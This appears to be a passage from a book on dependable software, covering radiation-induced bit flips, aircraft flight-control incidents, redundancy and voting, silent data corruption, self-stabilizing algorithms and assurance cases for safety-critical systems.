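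Dewi Daniels, an engineer who helped write the main standard for aircraft software, also suspects that upsets happen quite often at cruising altitude. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), he recalls working on landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that recorded every corruption it found, but he has no figures from those records.

Data centres have better counts of memory errors. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours per megabit in Google's servers, or about one every two to five hours per gigabyte. The errors were very unevenly distributed, with only about 8 per cent of memory modules having any in a year. They concluded that permanent defects, not stray particles, caused most of the errors.

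### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The drop lasted four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to the American investigators' account, republished on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

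The suspected cause was one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, named ELAC 2 as the cause, and mechanics replaced it. According to the French notice, the event probably happened while control was switching between ELACs.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data the flight controls needed. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), its alert to airlines, said the problem affected only one type of ELAC running software version L104. The alert warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, a job of about three hours.

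Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 6,000 were registered in the United States.

### What is known about the cause

The American investigation had not reached a conclusion in the latest account on NTSB Reports. It describes ELAC software design only as a "possible contributing factor", citing a preliminary assessment by Airbus. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued by the European regulator in July, still describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible factor. Neither regulator's directive mentions radiation.

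The case for radiation seems to rest on eliminating other explanations. *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, says Airbus tried various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except an upset. This is weaker evidence than finding the flipped bit, but an upset does no physical damage, so there may be nothing left to find.

Even if a particle was responsible, it probably did not come from a solar storm. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, call Airbus's wording "somewhat puzzling", because radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude. The big storm came 12 days later. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. If so, the danger was present on every flight, and grounding the aircraft during solar storms would not have removed it.

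AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports a different explanation from three passengers, who allege in a lawsuit that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot glitch involving the ELACs. The article mentions no court ruling on this claim.

Changing the software could fix a problem caused by radiation. The space physicist Matthew Owens suggests in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) that the older software presumably keeps upsets from becoming serious, though it doesn't prevent them. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* adds that new code could in theory be more exposed to upsets than the code it replaced, because of a condition it tests.

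Daniels also suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its programmers did not protect its critical data well enough. He presents this as a guess, and it should be treated as one until investigators publish more. It would explain why Airbus treated a return to L103+ as a remedy, but so would an ordinary programming error in L104 unrelated to radiation.

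### Correcting a flipped bit

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits, called check bits, with each piece of data. For example, the dough mixer's countdown of ten seconds is 1010 in binary. Each check bit in the table makes the number of ones in its group even, counting the check bit itself.

| Check | Data bits it covers | Those bits in 1010 | Check bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First, second, fourth | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
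| B | First, third, fourth | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| C | Second, third, fourth | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

If the first bit flips, the data becomes 0010. Checks A and B now come out odd, while C is still even. Only the first bit belongs to A and B but not to C, so the memory flips it back.

This scheme fails when two bits flip. If the first and second bits both change, the data becomes 0110, and checks B and C fail. That pattern indicates an error in the third bit, so the memory flips that bit and returns 0100. The mixer then waits four seconds instead of ten. Most error-correcting memories therefore add another check bit, which lets them detect two flips but not repair them. Daniels points out that error-correcting memory does not protect data in the processor's registers and cache.

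### Checksums, copies and resets

A checksum is a number calculated from a block of data. The computer recalculates it from time to time, and a different result means the block has changed. Checksums work well for data that should stay the same, such as the program itself, because the computer can reload it from permanent storage. They work less well for a countdown, since the program would have to update the checksum every time the count changed.

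The A380 landing-gear software kept three copies of each critical value that could change, one of them with every bit inverted. If one copy disagreed with the other two, the software restored it from them. Because of the inversion, a fault that set all three copies to zero would make them disagree, whereas three ordinary copies would agree on a wrong value. A simple majority vote would still choose zero, so the program has to treat such a disagreement as a possible sign that the majority is wrong.

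Aviation guidance that Daniels summarises also advises programmers to avoid testing for exact equality. Suppose a program counts up and stops when the count equals 10. If a flipped bit turns 9 into 25, the count skips 10 and the program keeps running. A test for "10 or more" would stop it.

A reset clears out corrupted data. Many systems have a watchdog timer, a separate clock that restarts the computer unless the program regularly signals that it is still running. The timer catches a program that has frozen, but not one that is still running but calculating the wrong dose. A computer cannot control anything while it restarts, so something else has to keep the machinery safe.

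### Three channels and a vote

Daniels describes redundancy as the main protection against upsets in aircraft. In the classic arrangement, three computers do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Let *p* be the probability that one computer gives a wrong answer during some period. If the computers fail independently, the probability that two or three of them are wrong is:

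3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.001, this comes to about 3 in a million, more than 300 times better than one computer alone. The formula counts two different wrong answers as a failure, although a voter could at least detect that no two computers agreed.

Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.0001 that a single fault defeats all three computers at once:

| Failures per million periods | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
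|---|---|---|
| Two or three independent failures | 3 | 0.03 |
| Shared fault | 100 | 100 |
| Total, approximately | 103 | 100 |

The shared fault accounts for about 97 per cent of the failures in the first column. Making every computer ten times more reliable hardly changes the total, so the money would be better spent on finding what the computers share, which could be a power supply, the voter, or a software rule like the one that shut down both Ariane units.

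Designers try to reduce shared faults by using different hardware and software in each channel. According to Astronomy, the A320's two ELACs and three other flight-control computers cross-check each other's calculations. But different programs can still share mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

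### One bad sensor unit out of three

On Qantas Flight 72, two of the three sensor units worked perfectly, and the aircraft still injured more than a hundred people. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was flying at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Each unit supplied the flight computers with the angle of attack, along with other data. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes how the computers combined the three values:

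- If all three were consistent, they used the average of units 1 and 2.
- If unit 1 or unit 2 differed significantly from the other two, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

Unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes. The rule ignored a single spike until it had passed, but it failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, because the second came just as the remembered value expired. Averaging two readings gives a bad one half the weight. If the true angle were 2 degrees and unit 1 reported 50, the average would be 26, which would look like a dangerously high nose.

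The computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, but almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of the injured seriously. Reviews, a safety assessment and testing during development had all failed to find the flaw. Proving that the computers followed their rule would not have revealed it either, unless someone had also tried to prove that one faulty unit could never cause a dive.

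Taking the middle of the three values would have hidden these spikes, since the middle of 2, 2 and 50 is 2. But this rule fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way. Seven weeks later, water froze in two of the three angle-of-attack sensors of an A320 near Perpignan in France, and they stuck at similar values. The aircraft's stall protection failed while the crew were testing it, and the aircraft crashed, killing all seven people on board.

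Some of the other defences would also have missed the fault in the Qantas unit. Its processor probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, and the unit sent out the result as valid. A checksum calculated after that would have matched. Switching the unit off and on cleared the fault, but its built-in tests were not designed to detect this kind of error, so nothing triggered a reset.

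ATSB could not determine what triggered the fault. It judged a software bug, interference and several other triggers unlikely, and had too little evidence to say whether a particle was involved. SIDC wrongly reports that the investigators found an upset extremely unlikely. The same fault occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, but two of the three were in the same unit. This suggests that a few units were unusually vulnerable, which an average failure rate would not reveal.

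### Processors that calculate wrongly

A damaged processor can give wrong answers without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) traced missing files at Facebook to one processor core. The core computed the integer part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it computed 1.1⁵² correctly. A decompression program used such a result as a file's size, treated the file as empty, and skipped it.

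*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few such cores in every several thousand machines at Google. One core made mistakes in encryption that cancelled out when it decrypted its own work, but decrypting the data on another machine produced gibberish. A test that encrypted and then decrypted a file on that core would have passed. A test of lean-zip's theorem that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original would also pass on a core whose mistakes cancelled out in the same way.

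Training a large AI model is especially exposed to silent corruption, because thousands of processors work on a single calculation for weeks. In its 2023 technical report on the Gemini models, Google said it expected such corruption to affect training every week or two. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 graphics processors, Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent corruption, a count that leaves out any corruption nobody noticed.

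In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Jeffrey Ma, Hengzhi Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how undetected hardware errors affect the training of language models. They ran the same training on healthy machines and on faulty ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but the models still ended up with different weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and some runs had sudden jumps in their error scores. Comparing each step with a healthy machine exposes such corruption, but doing this throughout training would roughly double the computing bill.

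### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers also inject faults to learn how a system responds. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) attacked Java, a language whose rules stop a program from treating one kind of data as another. They wrote a Java program that obeyed all the rules and filled the memory with references to one object, then heated the memory with a lamp until a bit flipped. If the flip changed a reference to point to the wrong kind of object, the program could use it to write anywhere in memory. A single flipped bit in the program's data let the program take over the Java system about 70 per cent of the time.

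The researchers warned that the same attack would work on proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. The attacking program can legitimately pass every check, then wait for a hardware error to break the proof's assumptions. An estimate based on how random hardware errors affect ordinary programs would therefore be too optimistic for a system that runs programs written by strangers.

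Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did something similar to AI hardware in *GPUHammer*, using Rowhammer on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. Rowhammer reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. One flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The damage depends on which bit flips. In the 16-bit format that many models use, flipping the last bit of the weight 0.5 changes it by about 0.0005, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 32,768. Nvidia recommended switching on error correction, which the researchers found could slow the model by up to 10 per cent.

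### Putting faults into a proof

A proof can allow for faults if its model includes them. The engineers write a fault model, which states what may go wrong, where and how often, and then treat a fault as one more step that can happen at any time. For the three copies of a critical value, *v*, the model could have three kinds of step:

- **Program step:** read the value by taking the majority of copies *a*, *b* and *c*.
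- **Fault step:** change one copy to anything at all, but only if no fault has occurred since the last repair.
- **Repair step:** set all three copies to the majority value.

In the notation used for the aircraft proof, the theorem is:

a = b = c = v → [(program step ∪ fault step ∪ repair step)*] majority(a, b, c) = v

The invariant is that at least two copies equal *v*, and that all three do if no fault has occurred since the last repair. It holds at the start, and reading changes nothing. A fault can occur only when all three copies are correct, so it leaves at least two correct. A repair then restores the third copy from the majority. The majority is therefore always *v*, whichever copy a fault affects and whichever bits it changes.

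The limit of one fault between repairs is a domain assumption that engineers can check against measured rates. If memory has six upsets per hour per gigabyte and the program repairs 16-bit copies every second, the chance that separate particles hit two of them in the same second is below one in 10²². The bigger danger is a single event that damages two copies, for instance because they are next to each other on a chip. Keeping them on separate chips makes the assumption more credible.

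Permanent damage also invalidates the proof, because the repair step cannot restore a copy that has a stuck bit. The next upset may then leave two copies wrong. The engineers would need to add stuck bits to the fault model, and probably a fourth copy to the design.

This fault model also leaves out faults in the processor. Even if the vote is right, a bit flip may then change the result in a register or send the program to the wrong instruction. Perry, Mackey and colleagues (2007) addressed some of these faults in *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language*. Their programs do every calculation twice, and the hardware compares the two results before writing anything to memory. The researchers proved that if at most one fault occurs during a run, a program that passes their checker either produces the same output as it would without the fault or stops before producing any wrong output.

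Their proof assumes that separate error correction protects the memory and that the comparison hardware works. It also counts stopping as success, which is reasonable for a bank transfer but not for a rocket in flight. Like the proof about three copies, it guarantees nothing after a second fault. A system that must recover from any amount of corruption in its variables needs to be self-stabilizing.

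## Designing programs that recover from any state

The proof about three copies of a critical value allowed for only one damaged copy between repairs. Some systems need a guarantee without such a limit, because nobody can predict how many variables a disturbance will change. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described such a guarantee in 1974. He called a system self-stabilizing if it is certain to return to proper behaviour from any state of its variables. How the system got into that state doesn't matter, as long as no further faults occur while it recovers.

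The guarantee has two parts, both defined in terms of legitimate states, which are the states the system's designers consider proper. Convergence means that the system reaches a legitimate state from any state in a finite number of steps. Closure means that every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. In Lamport's terms, convergence is a liveness property and closure is a safety property.

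The usual proof establishes only closure. Like the proof about the drug pump's dose, it covers only the states a program can reach from a correct start. If a fault puts the program in any other state, the program may never recover. Dijkstra wrote that all the comparable designs he knew could stay in an improper state forever, and usually did.

### Dijkstra's token ring

Suppose several machines must take turns using something they share, such as a stretch of single-track railway, but none of them can see the state of the whole system. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, arranged the machines in a ring. In his simplest solution, each machine stores a number and can read only its own number and its left neighbour's. A machine is "privileged" when its rule allows it to move, which means it has the turn. The ring is in a legitimate state when exactly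 one machine is privileged.

In one example, four machines numbered 0 to 3 form a ring, and each stores a number from 0 to 4. Machine 0's left neighbour is machine 3.

- **Machine 0:** if its number equals its left neighbour's, it adds 1 to its own (and 4 becomes 0).
- **Machines 1, 2 and 3:** if its number differs from its left neighbour's, it copies the neighbour's.

If every machine starts at 0, machine 0 changes to 1, machines 1, 2 and 3 copy the 1 in order, and then machine 0 changes to 2. The turn keeps passing round the ring this way forever. The ring visits only 20 of its 5⁴, or 625, possible states, and a typical proof needs to cover only those.

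Now suppose a fault changes the numbers to 3, 1, 4, 1, which is not one of the 20. Three machines are privileged at once, but two moves can leave only one:

| Numbers in machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Privileged | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | Machine 1 copies the 3 |
| 3, 3, 4, 1 | 2 and 3 | Machine 2 copies the 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 3 | Machine 3 copies the 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | Machine 0 changes to 4 |
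| 4, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | Machine 1 copies the 4 |

The privileged machines could move in a different order. If machine 2 moves first, the numbers become 3, 1, 1, 1 and the ring recovers in one move, whereas the slowest order takes four moves.

The rules work only if the machines can store enough different numbers. If they can store only 0 and 1, the ring can start at 0, 1, 0, 1, and machines 3, 2, 1 and 0 can move in that order. This leads to 1, 0, 1, 0, and four more moves in the same order lead back to 0, 1, 0, 1. Three machines are privileged throughout. Dijkstra therefore required at least as many numbers as machines. He also wrote that his crucial discovery was that the machines could not all be identical, which is why machine 0 has its own rule.

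### Why the ring always recovers

Dijkstra left out most of his proofs, but the argument for four machines and five numbers is short:

1. Some machine is always privileged. If machines 1, 2 and 3 are not, each has the same number as its left neighbour. All four numbers are then equal, so machine 0 is privileged.
2. Machine 0 keeps getting turns. Until it moves, machine 1 can copy at most once, machine 2 at most twice and machine 3 at most three times. After that, only machine 0 can move.
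3. Machine 0 soon has a number that no other machine has. The other three have at most three different numbers between them, and new numbers enter the ring only through machine 0. Since machine 0 counts upwards, it reaches a missing number within three moves.
4. Machine 0 then cannot move again until machine 3 has the same number, which can get there only by way of machines 1 and 2. By that time all four numbers are equal, and only machine 0 is privileged.

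Closure is easier to prove. A machine that moves loses its privilege, and its move can affect only its right neighbour, so the number of privileged machines never rises. It never falls to zero either, so once it reaches one it stays there.

This argument shows that the ring recovers within 27 moves, although the true limit is 13. Machine 0 moves at most three times, and the other machines together make at most six moves in each of the four intervals before, between and after those moves.

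### Recovery proofs checked by computer

*PADEC* (Altisen, Corbineau and Devismes, 2023) presents a library for proving such results in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. One of its proofs establishes the exact worst case for Dijkstra's ring by constructing a run that takes that long. For *n* machines, where *n* is at least four, the worst case is (3*n*² − 5*n* − 2)/2 moves. This gives 13 moves for four machines and 14,749 for a hundred, so a designer can calculate how long a large ring might misbehave.

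Convergence is usually the hard part. The standard method is to find a potential function, which gives each state a value that every step lowers and that cannot keep falling forever. This is difficult because a system may get worse before it gets better. In one widely studied algorithm, each computer in a network works out its distance from a chosen computer, the root. The root sets its distance to 0, and every other computer takes the smallest distance among its neighbours and adds 1. Suppose the root, A and B form a line, so their correct distances are 0, 1 and 2, and a fault changes A's distance to 6. If B moves first, it replaces its correct 2 with 7. A then corrects itself to 1, and B returns to 2.

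In *Revisited Convergence of Dolev et al's BFS Spanning Tree Algorithm*, Altisen and Bozga (2025) found a potential function for this algorithm and checked the proof in about 5,155 lines of Coq. The proof covers connected networks of every size and shape and does not assume that the computers get fair turns.

Other researchers have automated parts of the work. *Regular Abstractions for Array Systems* (2024) splits the claim that Dijkstra's ring stabilizes into three liveness properties and one safety property, which a tool can check separately. Some tools produce the self-stabilizing algorithm itself. *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026) describes general methods for converting algorithms that run once and stop into self-stabilizing ones that recover in time proportional to the original running time.

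These proofs still depend on assumptions. In Dijkstra's model, a machine reads its neighbour's number and changes its own in a single indivisible step, which real computers connected by a cable cannot do. *From State to Link-Register Model* (2026) converts algorithms written for this model into ones for a model in which neighbours communicate through registers on their links. A proof of recovery from "any state" may also exclude some states. *The Cross-Domain State Preservation Functor* (2026), a theory about keeping regulatory records consistent across blockchains, proves convergence in Isabelle/HOL from any "unlocked" state, provided that the computers take fair turns as leader.

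### Keeping the code and the computer working

Convergence guarantees that a program recovers from corrupted variables, but not from corrupted instructions. If a fault changed machine 2's rule so that it never copied anything, the turn would eventually reach machine 2 and stay there. Lenzen and Loss (2026) say in *Early-Stabilizing Counting* that the code must be protected against transient faults, for example by storing it in more resilient non-volatile memory.

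*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes a controller that works this way. A regular signal from outside resets the processor, which then reloads its program from a read-only chip. In each cycle the program reads its last state from stable storage, reads its inputs, and calculates its next state and output. The Italian electricity company ENEL hosted a trial of a prototype in a test control system.

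Reloading the code is not enough if the variables stay corrupted. A circuit in a particle detector on the CSES-02 satellite continually checks and rewrites the memory that defines the detector's logic. According to *Control and read-out of the HEPD-02 tracking system onboard CSES-02 satellite* (2025), the control logic may still be stuck in an invalid state after that repair. The designers added error correction for the stored state and a watchdog timer for the software.

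A self-stabilizing program also needs an operating system that recovers, because a program that never gets to run cannot correct anything. Dolev and Yagel (2008), in *Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems*, built prototypes on Intel Pentium processors using three approaches:

- **Reinstall everything:** the computer regularly reinstalls the whole operating system and restarts. This removes any corruption, but it also interrupts whatever the computer is doing.
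- **Reinstall the code and check the variables:** the computer restores the instructions and tests whether the variables satisfy stated conditions. It can keep work in progress, but only corruption that violates a condition will be noticed.
- **Write a tiny system for the purpose:** the designers make every part of a very small operating system self-stabilizing.

Corrupted software must not be able to switch off the mechanism that repairs it. *Stabilization enabling technology* therefore puts a simple reset device outside the processor. *Vivid*, an MIT thesis on spacecraft software, also uses a hardware watchdog as the last step in its chain of repairs. The trusted base of such a system still includes the watchdog and the memory that stores the original code, and permanent damage to either can prevent recovery.

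Ben-Gurion University's *Self-Stabilization Preserving Compiler* was a response to the finding that traditional compilers do not preserve self-stabilization. For example, an optimising compiler may delete a second check of a drug dose because the check can never fail in a run that starts correctly, but recovery depends on such checks. Brukman, Dolev and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Stabilization as a Foundation for Autonomic Computing*, combined these pieces, from a self-stabilizing processor up to the applications.

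### Ackley's case against efficiency

A self-stabilizing program keeps checking things that would never be wrong if the hardware worked perfectly. These checks can add very little running time. *Self-stabilization Overhead* (2018) measured a self-stabilizing storage system spread over several servers and found almost no slowdown for data objects of up to 512 kibibytes. But most programmers learn to remove repeated work, and David Ackley of the University of New Mexico thinks this habit is dangerous.

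In *Beyond efficiency*, Ackley (2013) criticises an attitude he calls "Correctness and Efficiency Only". Programmers with this attitude assume that the hardware is completely reliable, so they see redundancy as waste. Ackley argues that the redundancy they remove would have limited the damage from a fault. Nobody measures this loss, because a program can count as correct and fast no matter how badly it behaves when the hardware fails.

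Ackley demonstrated the point by sorting shuffled decks of 52 cards with bubble sort, quicksort and merge sort. Each method calls a comparison routine to decide which of two cards should come first, and Ackley made the routine give a random answer 10 per cent of the time. He measured the error in each result by adding up how far every card was from its proper place, so 0 is perfect and 1,352 is the worst possible. He then averaged the errors over 1,000 decks. Bubble sort, which programmers mock for being slow, had the lowest average error.

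The reason is easiest to see in merge sort, which combines two sorted piles by repeatedly taking the lower of the two top cards. Suppose one pile holds cards 1 to 26 and the other holds 27 to 52. If the first comparison gives the wrong answer, card 27 goes to the front, 26 places from where it belongs, and cards 1 to 26 each end up one place too late. That mistake adds 52 to the score, and if it happens in the final merge, no later step will correct it. Bubble sort only swaps neighbouring cards, so one wrong swap adds 2, and a later pass may reverse it.

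Quicksort and merge sort became competitive with bubble sort when Ackley repeated every comparison six times and used the most common answer. This works because the wrong answers were independent of each other. He then added a second fault, which made the routine repeat its previous answer half the time:

| Method | Average error with both faults |
|---|---|
| Bubble sort | Nearly 90 |
| Quicksort | More than 550 |
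| Merge sort | More than 650 |
| Quicksort or merge sort, with six repeats | More than 250 |

For comparison, a randomly shuffled deck has an average error of about 900. Repeating a question helps less when the same fault affects several answers, just as voting among computers helps less when they share a fault.

Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári had already run a similar test with more methods in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (2009). They sorted random numbers from 0 to 100 and added noise to both numbers before every comparison, so numbers close in value were the most likely to end up in the wrong order. For lists of 50 numbers, bubble sort was again more accurate than merge sort, and merge sort was more accurate than quicksort. But insertion sort was slow and also inaccurate, because one wrong comparison could affect the position of many other numbers.

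The most accurate method was a round-robin tournament, which compares every pair once and ranks the numbers by their wins. At 10 per cent noise, it was more accurate than bubble sort and made fewer comparisons. Merge sort offered the best compromise between accuracy and speed. These results support Ackley's claim that efficiency can reduce robustness, but extra work helps only if it corrects or outweighs earlier mistakes.

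Ackley's experiment also does not make bubble sort a good choice for most jobs. He notes that bubble sort would take years to sort a billion items, while quicksort took under ten minutes on his laptop. His scoring suits tasks in which a nearly sorted list is nearly as good as a sorted one. Even a small error may make a program fail if it searches the list by a method that requires perfect order.

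### Harm during recovery

Self-stabilization guarantees that a system eventually behaves correctly, but people can be hurt before then. If each privilege in Dijkstra's ring allows one train onto a single track, the state 3, 1, 4, 1 may let three trains on at once. The ring can recover within two moves, but the trains may already have collided. Altisen and Bozga acknowledge that safety guarantees do not hold during recovery, and Ackley concedes that a stabilizing program can behave incorrectly in the meantime.

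Several designs reduce this danger by maintaining a safety constraint during at least part of the recovery. *Towards a Universal Approach for Monotonic Searchability in Self-Stabilizing Overlay Networks* (2016) compares some of them. A system with "safe convergence" quickly reaches a state that is safe but perhaps inefficient, then stays safe while it improves, as long as nothing outside disturbs it. If a "super-stabilizing" system starts in a legitimate state and the network then changes once, such as when a link breaks, the system keeps its safety property while it adapts.

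*Ideal Stabilization* (2009) goes further by studying programs that meet their specification from every state, so they have no unsafe period. This is possible only if every state is acceptable. When a fault has already switched on a radiotherapy beam, the corrupted state breaks the safety constraint, and no program can undo the dose. Protection then has to come from outside the corrupted variables, for example from a hardware interlock like the Therac-20's.

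Designers can also treat common and rare faults differently. A 2002 message on an MIT course page describes "multitolerance", in which a system hides the effects of one class of faults and stabilizes after faults of another class. A drug pump could keep three copies of the dose, so that one damaged copy never affects the patient. If several copies disagreed, the pump could stop until it had recovered.

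Recovery has to be faster in a rocket than in a pump, which can usually wait a moment. The program must recover before the physical system reaches a state from which a fallback controller can't save it. A proof about the program's variables doesn't establish this, because restoring the variables doesn't correct the rocket's angle or the reactor's temperature. Engineers also need to set a time limit for recovery and show that it is short enough, using a hybrid model that covers both the program and the physical system.

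### Faults that keep coming

The guarantee also requires faults to stop long enough for the system to recover. *Self-Stabilizing Paxos* (2013) calls convergence under an endless stream of transient faults "clearly impossible". More generally, *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) says that the system stabilizes as long as its environment behaves well, but does not if the environment disturbs it faster than it can compensate.

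For a few variables in ordinary memory, this condition is easy to meet. At a thousand moves a second, a ring of four machines recovers within 13 milliseconds and a ring of a hundred within 15 seconds. A megabyte of memory in an aircraft may go a week between upsets. The danger is greater in large systems, where some part is nearly always recovering from a fault.

Lenzen and Loss show how much recovery speed matters in such a system. They consider machines that must agree on a shared count even if nearly a third of them are faulty and send arbitrary messages. A system of 100 machines can tolerate 33 faulty ones. Suppose each machine has a 9 per cent chance of a transient fault in every round. If a machine needs 34 rounds to recover, more than 33 will probably be out of action after about five rounds, and the system will fail. If it needs only two rounds, about 17 will be out of action at any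 time and the count can continue. Lenzen and Loss therefore designed an algorithm whose recovery time depends on how many machines are persistently faulty, not on the maximum number of faulty machines it can tolerate.

*Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) also drops the assumption that transient faults are rare. A system still needs some limit on faults, and this design keeps copies of the same data consistent as long as fewer than one third of the participants behave arbitrarily and fewer than one sixth suffer recurring transient faults.

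*Safe-NEureka* (2026) tested two ways for hardware that runs AI models aboard satellites to recover from errors. When software restarted the whole job after each error, the processor lost half its performance at about 2,000 faults per second. When the hardware went back only a short way and tried again, the processor lost half its performance at about a million faults per second. The experiment tested error recovery and not self-stabilization, but with either approach, a system that discards little work after each fault can keep going through many more of them.

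### Returning to the wrong behaviour

A system can also recover to dangerous behaviour. In PADEC, a proof of self-stabilization always refers to a stated specification, so, like any other proof of correctness, it doesn't show that the specification is safe. A self-stabilizing version of the original MCAS would have recovered from any memory corruption, then gone back to pushing the nose down whenever its one sensor read too high. If the corruption had disabled MCAS, recovery would have turned it back on.

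The specification may also be too weak. If designers call every state legitimate, any system that keeps moving converges at once, a case Dijkstra dismissed as trivial. He also required that each privilege occur in some legitimate state, and that the system be able to reach every legitimate state from any other. Without these conditions, a ring could settle into giving every turn to the same machine. Designers should check these conditions as carefully as the rest of the specification.

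A program may recover to a state that is consistent but wrong. In the counting problem that Lenzen and Loss study, machines that disagree may settle on any number, as long as they all have the same one and keep counting together. That is enough for taking turns, but hospital computers counting the hours since a patient's last dose could all agree on eight when the answer is two. Bubble sort has the same limit. If a fault turns a seven into a second queen, sorting will put both queens in the right place but never bring back the seven.

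A computer can recalculate a value from information that survives elsewhere, as the network algorithm recalculates distances from the links between computers, but it cannot recalculate a patient's weight or the time of the last dose. Designers therefore have to decide which values the system can recalculate, store protected copies of the rest, and specify what the system should do if those copies are lost too. The safest response for the pump may be to stop, sound an alarm and ask a nurse.

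## Deciding whether a verified system is safe enough to use

A hospital about to buy a verified pump may have a proof about the pump's program, a hazard analysis, test results and the opinions of its staff. An assurance case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

Daniel Jackson sets two conditions for what he calls a dependability case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use. An independent reviewer should be able to check the case with much less effort than it took to build. The argument should also be complete, so the developers must write down every assumption they have not justified and say who will deal with it. He prefers this to certifying software on the grounds that its makers followed an approved process and did some testing. The US Food and Drug Administration had certified a radiotherapy machine that gave patients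 in Panama fatal overdoses in 2001.

### A case for an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein. Suppose the drug pump from the earlier examples gives morphine, and a hospital wants to use it on its adult wards. The overall claim is that the pump will not give a patient on those wards a dangerous overdose. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Doubt left | Does the proof support it? |
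|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A dose within the limit is safe for every adult on these wards | Clinical studies and a pharmacist's review | The patient is taking no similar drug | A frail patient may need a lower limit | No |
| 2. If the program meets its specification and the domain assumptions hold, the dose reaching the patient stays within the limit | A machine-checked deduction, and tests of the specification | The formal statements mean what their writers intended | Someone may have written a formula wrongly | Yes |
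| 3. The program meets its specification | A machine-checked proof, with a log of the full run | The compiler, drivers and proof checker work | The trusted base may contain a fault | Yes |
| 4. The domain assumptions hold on the wards | An STPA study, flow measurements and a trial on one ward | The other wards work like the one in the trial | A nurse may enter pounds, or a loose syringe may let morphine run in by gravity | No |
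| 5. If one of the other claims fails, a separate flow sensor closes a clamp in time | Tests with deliberate faults | The sensor and the program share no parts and no wrong numbers | One event may defeat both | No |

If claims 1 to 4 are true, the dose stays within a safe limit. Claim 5 is there in case any of this is wrong. The safety case covers only overdoses, so the hospital needs others for patients left in pain and for air in the tube.

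The proofs support two of the five claims. Many suppliers would have proved only claim 3, leaving the buyer to establish the other four. The deduction in claim 2 also helps with claim 4, because it produces the list of assumptions that someone has to check on the wards. That list would include "Morphine enters the vein only when the motor turns," which a nurse who has seen a syringe come loose might dispute.

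A completed table can look more convincing than it should. The hospital should ask someone who did not write the safety case to describe how each claim could be false.

### From a proof to a probability

Regulators often state safety targets as probabilities, but a proof does not provide one. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains how to get from a proof to a probability.

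The best-known target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under American guidance, such a failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole life of an aircraft type. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about 10 million hours. If each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures over those hours, so each must have a probability of about 1 in a billion per hour.

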